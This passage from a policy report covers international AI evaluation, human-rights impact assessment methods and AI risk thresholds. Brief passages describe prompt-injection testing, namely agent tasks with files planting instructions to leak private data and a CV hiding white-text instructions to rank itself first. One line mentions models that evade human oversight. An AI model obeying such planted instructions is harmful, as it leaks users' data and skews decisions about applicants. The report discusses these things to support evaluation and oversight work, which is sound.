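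The July guidance doesn't cover AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or tests of propensity (how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do). It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so governments can't learn from it which scores are unacceptable.

### What the Network's members agree on

The guidance builds on eight points of consensus that the members published in February 2026, after their San Diego meeting. Most of these points concern the procedure above. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members also agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They want tests to cover different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another.

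Members left five questions open, including how to test a whole AI system. The model is the trained software that produces an output, while the system also includes the instructions, databases, tools and filters that a company adds. The same model could be used in a school tutor and a debt collection service. Members agree that evaluators should test systems, but they haven't settled on a method. Singapore's institute has since proposed one, which AISI summarises. Testers would identify the risks relevant to the system, build a realistic environment and representative data, and measure both the outcome and how the system reached it.

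Members also haven't decided whether evaluations should use a risk model, a theory of how what is measured could lead to real-world harm. Some evaluators already use one, but others run public benchmarks with no particular harm in mind. This matters for the division of labour because a good risk model requires knowledge of people and institutions outside the model. An evaluator can measure how persuasively a model writes, but needs to know something about voters and the media to say whether the model could affect an election.

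The other three questions are what to prioritise when money and time are short, how much to disclose, and how flexible a standard report template should be. France's institute suggests starting with the decision the results are meant to inform. In July 2026 NAAIMES still listed priorities for evaluators with limited resources as an open question. Canada's institute argues for openness in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED). It would, however, withhold details that could help attackers, such as data sets on hacking and successful ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

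### Three joint tests

The Network's members have learned much of this by testing the same models together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the exercise as a proof of concept and chose tasks that were already easy for leading models.

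One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. The Singaporean, US and British teams all gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore measured a score of 89.9% and the US measured 96.4%. When the teams compared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%. The original gap between Singapore and the US came from their test code, but anyone who had seen only the first scores could have thought that the two governments disagreed about the model.

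A second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The teams reported an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what the model returns is correct) with recall (how much of the correct material it returns). The UK scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. This time the teams deliberately used different prompts. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining its instructions, so the gap of more than nine points between the US and the UK reflects how they prompted the model.

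On the remaining benchmark, which covers fourteen languages, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. However, the American testers supplied all their reasoning examples in English, which may have exaggerated the difference.

In the next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, the members tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automated grader's results looked fairly similar across languages. When fluent speakers read the answers, they found errors in the grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, so the apparent similarity was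 partly a product of the grader. The members also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, including some translated into Japanese and Korean. Agreeing on prompts beforehand saved them time when they compared results.

The most ambitious exercise tested agents. The members published its first results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account and lists participants from nine of the ten members. It lists none from the United States, although the testers used American code for one of the benchmarks.

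In the part that Singapore led, two unnamed models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending messages. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with fraud. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. The larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks (33% to 57% depending on the language), and the smaller one passed 23% (14% to 35%). The best pass rates in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99%, but that exercise used different models and topics.

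These rates reflect both safety and competence. An agent could fail by committing the fraud, refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so a 46% pass rate doesn't mean the model behaved dangerously the other 54% of the time. The samples were also small. If we treat the 156 tasks as a random sample, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points, so minor differences between languages mean little.

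The testers also compared the judgements of two language-model graders with those of human annotators. One grader disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. The graders were usually more lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account as harmless.

The humans also disagreed with one another. Some tasks raised questions with no obvious right answer, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers settle such questions before testing. This is sensible, but a privacy lawyer may be better qualified than an engineer to settle them.

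In the part on hacking, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two other models 119 tasks and varied one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference, but the choice of benchmark made a large one. In 2024, prompting had changed a score by more than nine points, so evaluators can't assume in advance whether prompts will matter. For 45 of the 79 tasks on one benchmark, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single run could have misled evaluators about more than half the tasks.

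These exercises suggest that governments that want to compare scores should exchange code, settings and logs as well as the scores themselves. None of them examined a product in use at an employer, bank or hospital.

### The Council of Europe's method

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines a general method with lists of questions and examples. Public bodies and companies can use it voluntarily, and states that join the Framework Convention on AI may meet their duties under the convention with another method.

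The method has four parts, and a team can reorder them or use only some. In the first, the context-based risk analysis, the team describes the system's purpose, its data and the role of human staff, and identifies the people it could affect. The team then looks for risk factors in the setting where the organisation will use the system, in its design and in its deployment. A history of discrimination in the sector is one such factor, and poorly trained operators are another. For each possible harm, the team makes an initial judgement of four variables:

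- scale, or how serious the harm would be;
- scope, which includes how many people it would affect, for how long, and how vulnerable they are;
- reversibility, or how far those people could get back to their earlier position;
- probability.

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. The Council of Europe lets the team decide how to combine the variables, and this choice can change the result. If a team rates scale and scope from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, a catastrophic harm to one person (5 × 1) gets the same rating as a trivial harm to an entire population (1 × 5). The Council of Europe suggests taking account of both kinds of harm, but a team that looks only at the product can't tell them apart.

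The team can end the assessment at this point if the risks are negligible, or drop the system if it is incompatible with human rights. The Council of Europe provides "zero questions" to help with this decision, including whether an existing process would solve the problem better and whether the available data are good enough. An evaluator testing a model would rarely have reason to ask whether an organisation needs it.

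The second part is consultation. The team seeks out people who are at particular risk from the system or have little influence over it, and consults them in ways they can realistically take part in. Team members also consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. In the third part, the risk and impact assessment, they use what they have learned to reassess the four variables, looking especially at groups that could suffer more than others and at effects that build up over time.

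The last part is a plan for dealing with the harms. The preferred option is to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and finally to compensate them. The plan should also include who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, how people can seek a remedy. The team then repeats the assessment over the system's life, since the software, its uses and the people it affects may change. The Council of Europe published the method in April 2026 and planned to produce the detailed materials on consultation later that year.

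### UNESCO's method

UNESCO wrote its *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) mainly for officials who buy AI systems for governments, although developers can use it too. The first part consists of scoping questions. Officials describe the system, partly with categories from the OECD's classification framework, and check that it isn't intended for social scoring or mass surveillance. They also have to justify using AI for the task, assign responsibilities and plan how to involve the people affected.

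The second part covers the principles of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, including safety, fairness, privacy and human oversight. For each principle, officials ask whether adequate procedures are in place and what good and bad effects the system could have in its setting. The assessment also covers remedy, with a scoping question on whether users can opt out of the system's output, challenge it or reverse it. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the completed assessment.

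Because the tool is for buyers, officials can use it before committing any money. They can put its questions to bidders, consider the answers when choosing a supplier, and write requirements into the contract. HUDERIA gives a fuller procedure for judging how severely a system could affect people's rights, but it isn't built around a purchase.

### How much the two methods have been used

There is little public evidence of their use. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study from a network for public servants, describes pilots in seven organisations. Bogotá's city government assessed its chatbot for residents, five Peruvian public bodies assessed systems in areas such as farming and energy regulation, and a private firm in Paraguay assessed a chatbot that it uses with company data. A team typically needed one or two sessions of about half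 a day each.

Participants said the assessment led them to examine issues they had overlooked. In Bogotá these included how the city managed residents' data. But the published accounts don't show whether any of the organisations changed its system as a result, and people who volunteer for a pilot may view it more favourably than most. Participants asked for plainer language and an online version, and UNESCO says it is revising the tool in response.

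There is less evidence about HUDERIA. The Council of Europe launched a training academy and an online platform in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*. *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments*, by the AI auditing company BABL AI, mentions pilots but does not establish how many there were. There seems to be no public count of completed assessments, so it is hard to tell whether HUDERIA has ever led an organisation to change or abandon a system.

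### A recruitment assistant under both methods

Suppose a regional employment agency handles 10,000 job applications a year, the Council of Europe's example of a moderately large deployment. The agency buys a recruitment assistant that a software supplier built on a frontier model. The assistant scores each CV against the job description and gives recruiters a shortlist.

An evaluator would first ask what the agency wants from the shortlist. In NAAIMES's hiring example, an employer who worries about missing strong candidates should prioritise recall, and one who wants to filter out unqualified candidates should prioritise precision. To measure either, the evaluator needs a set of correct answers, perhaps past shortlists drawn up by experienced recruiters. If those recruiters were biased, a high score would partly show that the assistant had reproduced their bias.

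The evaluator could test for bias directly with 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests one ethnic group in version A and another in version B. Suppose the assistant treats both versions alike in 920 pairs, shortlists only version A in 55 and only version B in 25. Version A then has an advantage of 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 4.7 points. With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would include zero, and the evaluator couldn't rule out chance.

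An applicant might hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to rank that CV first. The evaluator could try this to see whether it works, much as the Network used planted instructions in its test of agents. The evaluator could also submit the same CV ten times to see whether the score stays the same, or compare CVs in several languages.

The team doing the impact assessment would start with the agency and its applicants. The Council of Europe's examples include recruitment as a high-impact function, and the risk that a screening tool trained on past hiring decisions will repeat past discrimination. From interviews with recruiters, the team might learn that on busy days they read only the shortlisted applications. The agency may believe that a person makes every decision when the assistant makes the decision for most applicants. The Council of Europe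 warns about this kind of "illusory" oversight.

Consulting applicants might show the team that the online form doesn't work with screen readers, so some blind people never reach the assistant. Even an unbiased model would not help them. The team might also hear from people whose careers were interrupted by illness or childcare and who want to explain the gap to somebody.

The team would then judge how severe the harm is. Losing the chance of a job is serious for the applicant and hard to reverse once somebody else has the post. The agency could avoid the harm by limiting the assistant to checking that applications are complete, or reduce it by having recruiters review a sample of rejected CVs every week. It could also restore applicants' chances by telling them that it uses AI and letting them ask for a human decision while the vacancy is still open.

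| Question about the assistant | What an evaluator can find | What an impact assessment team can find |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing only the name on a CV change the result? | The size of the effect and its uncertainty | Whether anyone has tested for it |
| Can hidden text in a CV manipulate the ranking? | Whether particular attacks work | Who would have a motive to try, and who would lose out |
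| Do recruiters look at rejected applications? | Nothing, from the model alone | Actual practice, from interviews and records |
| Who can't get as far as the assistant? | Nothing, from the model alone | Barriers that applicants report |
| Can an applicant get a wrong decision changed? | Nothing, from the model alone | Whether a procedure exists and people can use it |
| Does the agency need AI for this task? | How the assistant compares with human recruiters on a set of CVs | Whether a simpler process would do |

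Some conclusions require both. If 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to the disadvantaged group, a 3-point gap means about 60 fewer of them reach the shortlist each year, or between 25 and 95 given the confidence interval. The gap comes from the evaluation, and the number of applicants comes from the agency's records. The estimate also assumes that the test CVs resemble real ones, which someone who knows the agency's applicants would have to check.

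### What each method leaves unknown

The evaluator in this example tested the finished assistant. A safety institute is more likely to have tested only the frontier model underneath it, before the supplier wrote its instructions or the agency chose a cut-off score. Such a test is weak evidence of how the agency's assistant treats applicants. The model might treat names fairly when asked a general question, but the assistant could penalise mothers because the supplier told it to favour continuous employment. A supplier can also remove names from CVs and so prevent a bias that the institute had found in the model.

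Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. One successful attack with hidden text shows that the weakness is real, but even after twenty attacks fail, another evaluator with more time or better prompts might find one that works. Good elicitation makes a negative result more convincing but not certain.

An impact assessment team without access to the model depends on what other people disclose. UNESCO acknowledges that officials may be unable to answer some of its questions and suggests passing those to the supplier. But a company bidding for a contract has an incentive to give reassuring answers, and it may not know the true ones if it only pays the developer for access to the model. UNESCO also asks whether a system builds on an off-the-shelf model such as ChatGPT, but the agency cannot learn from the answer how often the technology makes mistakes.

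The Council of Europe deals with this partly by treating inadequate testing as a risk factor. A team using HUDERIA can therefore record that nobody has checked the assistant for bias, and recommend that the agency wait until somebody has. The team would still need an evaluator to find the 3-point gap, and another test if the developer later replaced the model.

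## Safety thresholds: what is measured and what is decided

An evaluator can report that a recruitment assistant puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage of 3 percentage points, or that a model completes a third of a set of hacking tasks. To decide whether to act on such figures, a government also needs a threshold, a level at which a duty, a safeguard or a halt applies. Setting a threshold involves both measuring and deciding how much harm to accept, so it is a good test of whether the two kinds of work can be separated.

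### Three kinds of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds by what they measure: computing power, capability or risk.

A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a category that includes harm to fundamental rights, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach this total in about twelve days. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. An American executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Training compute is convenient for regulators because developers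 can forecast it before training begins. But it is a crude guide to danger, since an efficiently trained model can be more capable than a larger one. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. For example, it might apply when a model gives real help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must add safeguards before going further. Some experts also use the term "red lines" for capabilities that no safeguard would make acceptable. Capability is more closely related to harm than computing power is, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

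A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, measured by its probability and severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Regulators more often set separate probability limits for accidents of different sizes. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

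Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three but also the hardest to apply to AI, because there have been few incidents from which to estimate probabilities. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold.

An example with invented figures shows how a capability threshold could be derived from a limit on risk. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, and that a government will tolerate an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk from AI. A model that raised each group's chance to 1.5 in 10,000 would reach that limit, since 20 × 0.5/10,000 is 0.1%. The capability threshold would therefore be a 50% increase in the success rate. Evaluators could test for an increase of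 that size by giving volunteers harmless stand-in tasks, with and without the model, and intelligence agencies would have to estimate the number of groups. The government would have to decide the 0.1-point limit, because measurement cannot settle how much risk to tolerate.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, publicly promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and explain its choice. It would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

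The next day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be "severe" without safeguards, a milder word. Their examples were models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

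"Severe" describes the size of a risk, while "intolerable" means that somebody refuses to accept it. Taken literally, the governments undertook to describe the risks and the companies undertook to decide which ones to tolerate. One would expect the reverse if elected governments were responsible for value judgements. The ministers planned to work on thresholds with companies, civil society and academia rather than hand them to the safety institutes. They wanted the institutes to share evaluation data and develop testing guidelines.

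Governments do not appear to have agreed on any thresholds by the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, though companies did produce safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many described their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. A promise to stay below an intolerable level of risk commits a company to little if it doesn't define that level. This omission deserves more weight than the total scores, because the standard was demanding and one of the researchers had helped to devise it.

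Legislators have since given the frameworks some force. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own, so the state enforces thresholds that the company has largely chosen itself. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the AI Office.

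In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy on catastrophic risks and dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it stopped alone. They add that the old policy had an escape clause for this situation, and that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and will now publish regular reports on its models' risks. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why in public, as Anthropic did, but the change is still hard to reconcile with a promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold.

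### The institutes and the OECD

*AI Safety Institutes*, the 2024 expert post on the OECD's AI policy site, proposed a larger role for the institutes than the ministers had. It suggested that the institutes could agree on compatible compute thresholds, which would trigger evaluations or other responses, and help determine where a model's risks become intolerable. The post credited governments with agreeing on the "intolerable" standard in Seoul, but the companies, not the governments, had used that word.

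The Network has not taken up this proposal in its joint guidance, which does not cover how to interpret scores. The British institute did work on thresholds, but with the OECD.

The OECD had opened its own *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* in July 2024. The organisers explained that thresholds can involve technical factors, such as error rates, and human values, such as social or legal norms. They asked six open questions, including whether compute thresholds were appropriate and what requirements should apply to systems that exceed a threshold. Forty-five people took part before the extended deadline of 1 October. The organisers also invited 379 experts to complete a survey, and 166 did at least part of it.

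Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reported the results of both. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average ratings on who should be involved were fairly clear:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
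| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Intergovernmental organisations should provide input | 1.19 |
| The public should provide input | 0.66 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the process | 1.54 |

The experts agreed much less on where to put a threshold or how to justify it. Their average score was exactly zero on whether a company should be barred from releasing any system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they distrusted current estimates of risk. Company respondents were less keen than others on notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

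The survey is good evidence of what a policy community thinks about procedure, but weaker evidence of what the public would accept, because most of the people invited already belonged to the OECD's network of experts, and almost half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The organisers also did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the results may overstate support for them.

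At the Paris summit, the British institute and the OECD's AI unit brought together experts from AI companies, the EU AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post about the meeting, participants acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements" and that putting a probability on a risk can conceal those judgements. They did not settle how to measure each kind of threshold or what should happen when a model crosses one.

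A safety institute and a multilateral body worked on thresholds side by side, but neither set a level. EU legislators and an American president set the compute thresholds that gained legal force, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively.

### The argument from measurement and value

An argument for dividing the work on thresholds goes like this:

1. Measuring a risk is a technical task.
2. Deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement.
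3. Technical bodies have no authority to make value judgements for the public.
4. Therefore, somebody else should set the level.

Peter Kyle relied on a version of it in his Munich speech.

An evaluator has to choose what to measure, and that choice already reflects a view about which harms matter. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold that counts only harm within twelve months would miss a biological weapon that takes years to develop, and that one that counts only direct effects would leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI.

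The baseline for assessing risk is also a choice. Many developers assess only "marginal" risk, the risk their model adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for using inconsistent baselines. If two companies release equally dangerous models and each uses the other's as its baseline, both can report that they have added no risk.

Even after these choices, the results may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.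 Whether that is right depends on which mistake is worse, restricting a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one. Evaluators can estimate how likely each mistake is, but they can't measure how much worse one is than the other.

Defenders of the first premise can reply that evaluators can declare such choices and let others review them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies this idea to acceptable failure rates. Under its proposed certification scheme, someone other than the developer must set the rate before the system can pass or fail. The rate and its justification go on record, where regulators can audit them and affected people can contest them. An evaluator could likewise record and justify the harms, groups, time period and baseline used in a test, so that someone who thought twelve months too short could ask for a longer period.

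I think the reply supports a weaker premise, that measurement is mostly technical once somebody has openly decided what to measure. It works best for tests that outsiders can inspect, because the public can't contest hidden choices, and evaluators often have good reasons to keep the details of a weapons test secret.

The second premise is better supported, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one technology has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, and another kills exactly one person every year. The first technology's expected toll is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or one death a year, so the two are equally dangerous in expected deaths.

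Suppose one technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a major accident, and another kills 100 people over a century. Many people would not treat them alike. The first will probably kill nobody in that century, since the chance of at least one accident is only about 1% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). Some people would still put more effort into preventing the accident, because it could wipe out a town and overwhelm the hospitals around it. Others would start with the deaths that are certain to happen. They could agree on every figure and still disagree about what to do, so better measurement wouldn't resolve the dispute.

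The probability of a rare disaster is much harder to estimate than the rate of deaths that occur regularly every year. If the true chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. How much caution this uncertainty justifies is a value judgement.

Regulators have set very different limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of that difference may reflect the benefits of each activity or the cost of making it safer. But most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few appear to have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Those costs and benefits are partly matters of fact, so whoever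 sets a limit for AI will need technical advice.

The third premise is mistaken because a body can have both technical expertise and the authority to set limits. Nuclear and aviation regulators are highly technical, and they set limits on the risk of death because legislators gave them that job. Most AI safety institutes have no such power, but a parliament could give it to them. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) likewise favours a larger role for regulators with political legitimacy, along with input from affected groups.

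The premise is more convincing when applied to private bodies. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that standards organisations and AI providers lack the legitimacy and competence to decide when an infringement of fundamental rights is acceptable. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) adds that companies have wide discretion over their own risk management, so they can easily avoid questions of value, perhaps without noticing.

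Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, rates cooperation among the institutes of the Seoul signatories high on expertise and low on legitimacy. She still thinks this group is best suited to agreeing on safety thresholds, because its members share a "risk appetite" and can act quickly. This is a reasonable argument for thresholds that apply within those countries, but a weaker one for thresholds on a model that people can use or misuse anywhere, because most of the affected governments would have had no say.

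The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its fourth line suggests, namely that an institute should not set the acceptable level of risk unless a legislature has authorised it to. A national parliament or regulator would satisfy the argument just as well as the OECD or UNESCO, so it doesn't show that either of those bodies should set the level instead. If no public body sets a level, companies will go on setting one in practice each time they decide to release a model.

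### Averages and individual rights

Even a legitimate body can choose a threshold that hides a serious harm. Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to decide claims for benefits, and the government allows it to refuse no more than 1% of applicants wrongly. The system wrongly refuses 3% of applicants from a minority that makes up 5% of the total, and 0.5% of everybody else. The average error rate is:

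0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.475% + 0.15% = 0.625%

The system passes, although its error rate is six times higher for the minority than for the majority. Out of 100,000 applicants, it wrongly refuses 625. The minority makes up 5% of applicants but receives 150 of those refusals, or 24%.

Because the minority is small, its error rate could rise to 10.5% before the average reached the 1% limit. A stricter limit on the average wouldn't necessarily help. If the government lowered the limit to 0.6%, the agency could comply by cutting the majority's error rate from 0.5% to 0.47%, without making the system more accurate for minority applicants.

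A better remedy is to apply the 1% limit to each group separately, which the system then fails to meet. Somebody still has to decide which groups to check. Disabled people within the minority, for instance, might have an even higher error rate that is hidden by the minority's average.

Human rights reasoning starts with the individual applicant. A woman who is entitled to a benefit and doesn't receive it gains nothing from the system's accuracy in other people's cases. Lawyers and philosophers therefore often treat rights as limits on what a state may do to each person, not as quantities to add up and average. Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints". On this view, the agency can't justify its treatment of the minority by pointing to the 0.625%. A limit for each group wouldn't be enough either, because everyone the system wrongly refuses has a claim to a correct decision.

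Regulators can design risk thresholds to protect individuals, even though thresholds lend themselves to averaging. Many safety regulators limit the risk to any one person as well as the risk of accidents that kill large groups, so an operator can't offset a high danger to one household with low danger to everybody else. American oil and gas facilities must observe stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

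Rights law allows some rights to be weighed against other interests. The ban on torture is absolute, but a state may restrict privacy or freedom of expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. Unequal treatment can also be lawful if the state has an objective justification and uses proportionate means. A court that examined the benefits system might therefore ask why the minority's error rate is higher, whether the agency could have used a less harmful method, and what it would cost to fix the problem. To answer, the agency would need the separate error rates of 3% and 0.5%, which it will have only if somebody asked the evaluator to report results by group.

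## The arguments for dividing the work, and the objections

One international organisation could in principle employ both the evaluators who measure how often a benefits system makes mistakes and the lawyers who judge whether it treats people unlawfully. Governments haven't built one for AI. None of them seems to have published a full case for keeping the work apart, but researchers and officials have defended most parts of it. The case has four premises:

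1. The two kinds of work need different skills, which are scarce and which people learn separately.
2. Testers need confidential access to models and security information, which an organisation with many member states could not protect.
3. A small group can move fast and a universal one can confer legitimacy, so each should do what its size allows.
4. A narrow technical agenda can survive political disagreements that would wreck a broader one.

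### One organisation or several

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that might need doing internationally and groups them into four possible institutions, each with precedents. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, much as the CERN laboratory does for particle physics. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and a Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology. Nobody has founded any of the four in quite this form, but existing bodies do parts of their work.

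| Function | Proposed institution | Who does some of it now |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | AI Safety Project | National institutes, partly through the Network |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | UN panel, OECD |
| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | Companies |
| Distribute AI and enable access to it | Frontier AI Collaborative | Companies, UN agencies |
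| Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | OECD, standards organisations; the Network for testing methods |
| Support the use of standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | OECD, through guidance |
| Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | EU AI Office, within the EU |
| Control inputs such as chips | Advanced AI Governance Organization | National export controls |

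The map supports some division of labour, since a research project has trouble getting access to models, while a rule-making body has trouble persuading states to join. But Ho and colleagues accepted that governments could group the functions differently, and thought the commission and the research project were an obvious pair. They also did not separate safety from rights. They listed privacy and bias among the matters for domestic rules, and mentioned the Council of Europe's treaty, then under negotiation, only in passing. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and their subject was the most advanced models, so the map is a weak guide to where rights work belongs.

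Political scientists call an arrangement like the one in the right-hand column a "regime complex". A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in some area. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines a regime complex as a network of three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping members and potentially troublesome interactions. Scholars at first also stressed the lack of a clear hierarchy among the regimes, but later debated whether the definition needs it, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of Maas's book on AI governance. The AI bodies fit either version, because many states belong to several of them and no body can overrule another.

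Without a hierarchy, two bodies can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so until states amended it, the treaty was promoting what climate negotiators wanted to reduce. Something similar could happen with AI on a smaller scale. The Network advises evaluators to keep full logs, while a privacy body might want them to delete any personal data in those logs. A national court could settle such a conflict within one country, but no international body has the authority to settle it for all countries.

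Cihon and colleagues weighed one central organisation against many. A central body has more influence, and there are fewer meetings to attend, so poorer countries and charities can afford to go. But it takes long to set up, and its failures do more harm because everything depends on it. It also has to choose between strict rules, which put off members, and loose ones, which achieve little. Some other considerations could favour either side. For example, "forum shopping", in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them, can break a deadlock or block a proposal. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation and that much depends on the details. So the theory doesn't favour separate bodies in general, and the case for them in AI depends on whether the four premises are true.

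### Scarce skills

The best evidence on skills comes from the British institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government, although it pays less than the private sector. A specialised institute with access to unreleased models probably appeals to engineers more than a general policy department would. The separation between safety and ethics researchers at technical conferences also suggests that few people know both fields well.

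There is much less evidence about lawyers. Human rights law is an established profession, and the shortage is more likely to be of lawyers who can read an evaluation report, or of engineers who know what discrimination law requires of an employer. Putting the two professions in separate organisations doesn't produce such people, and may make it harder for lawyers and engineers to learn from each other.

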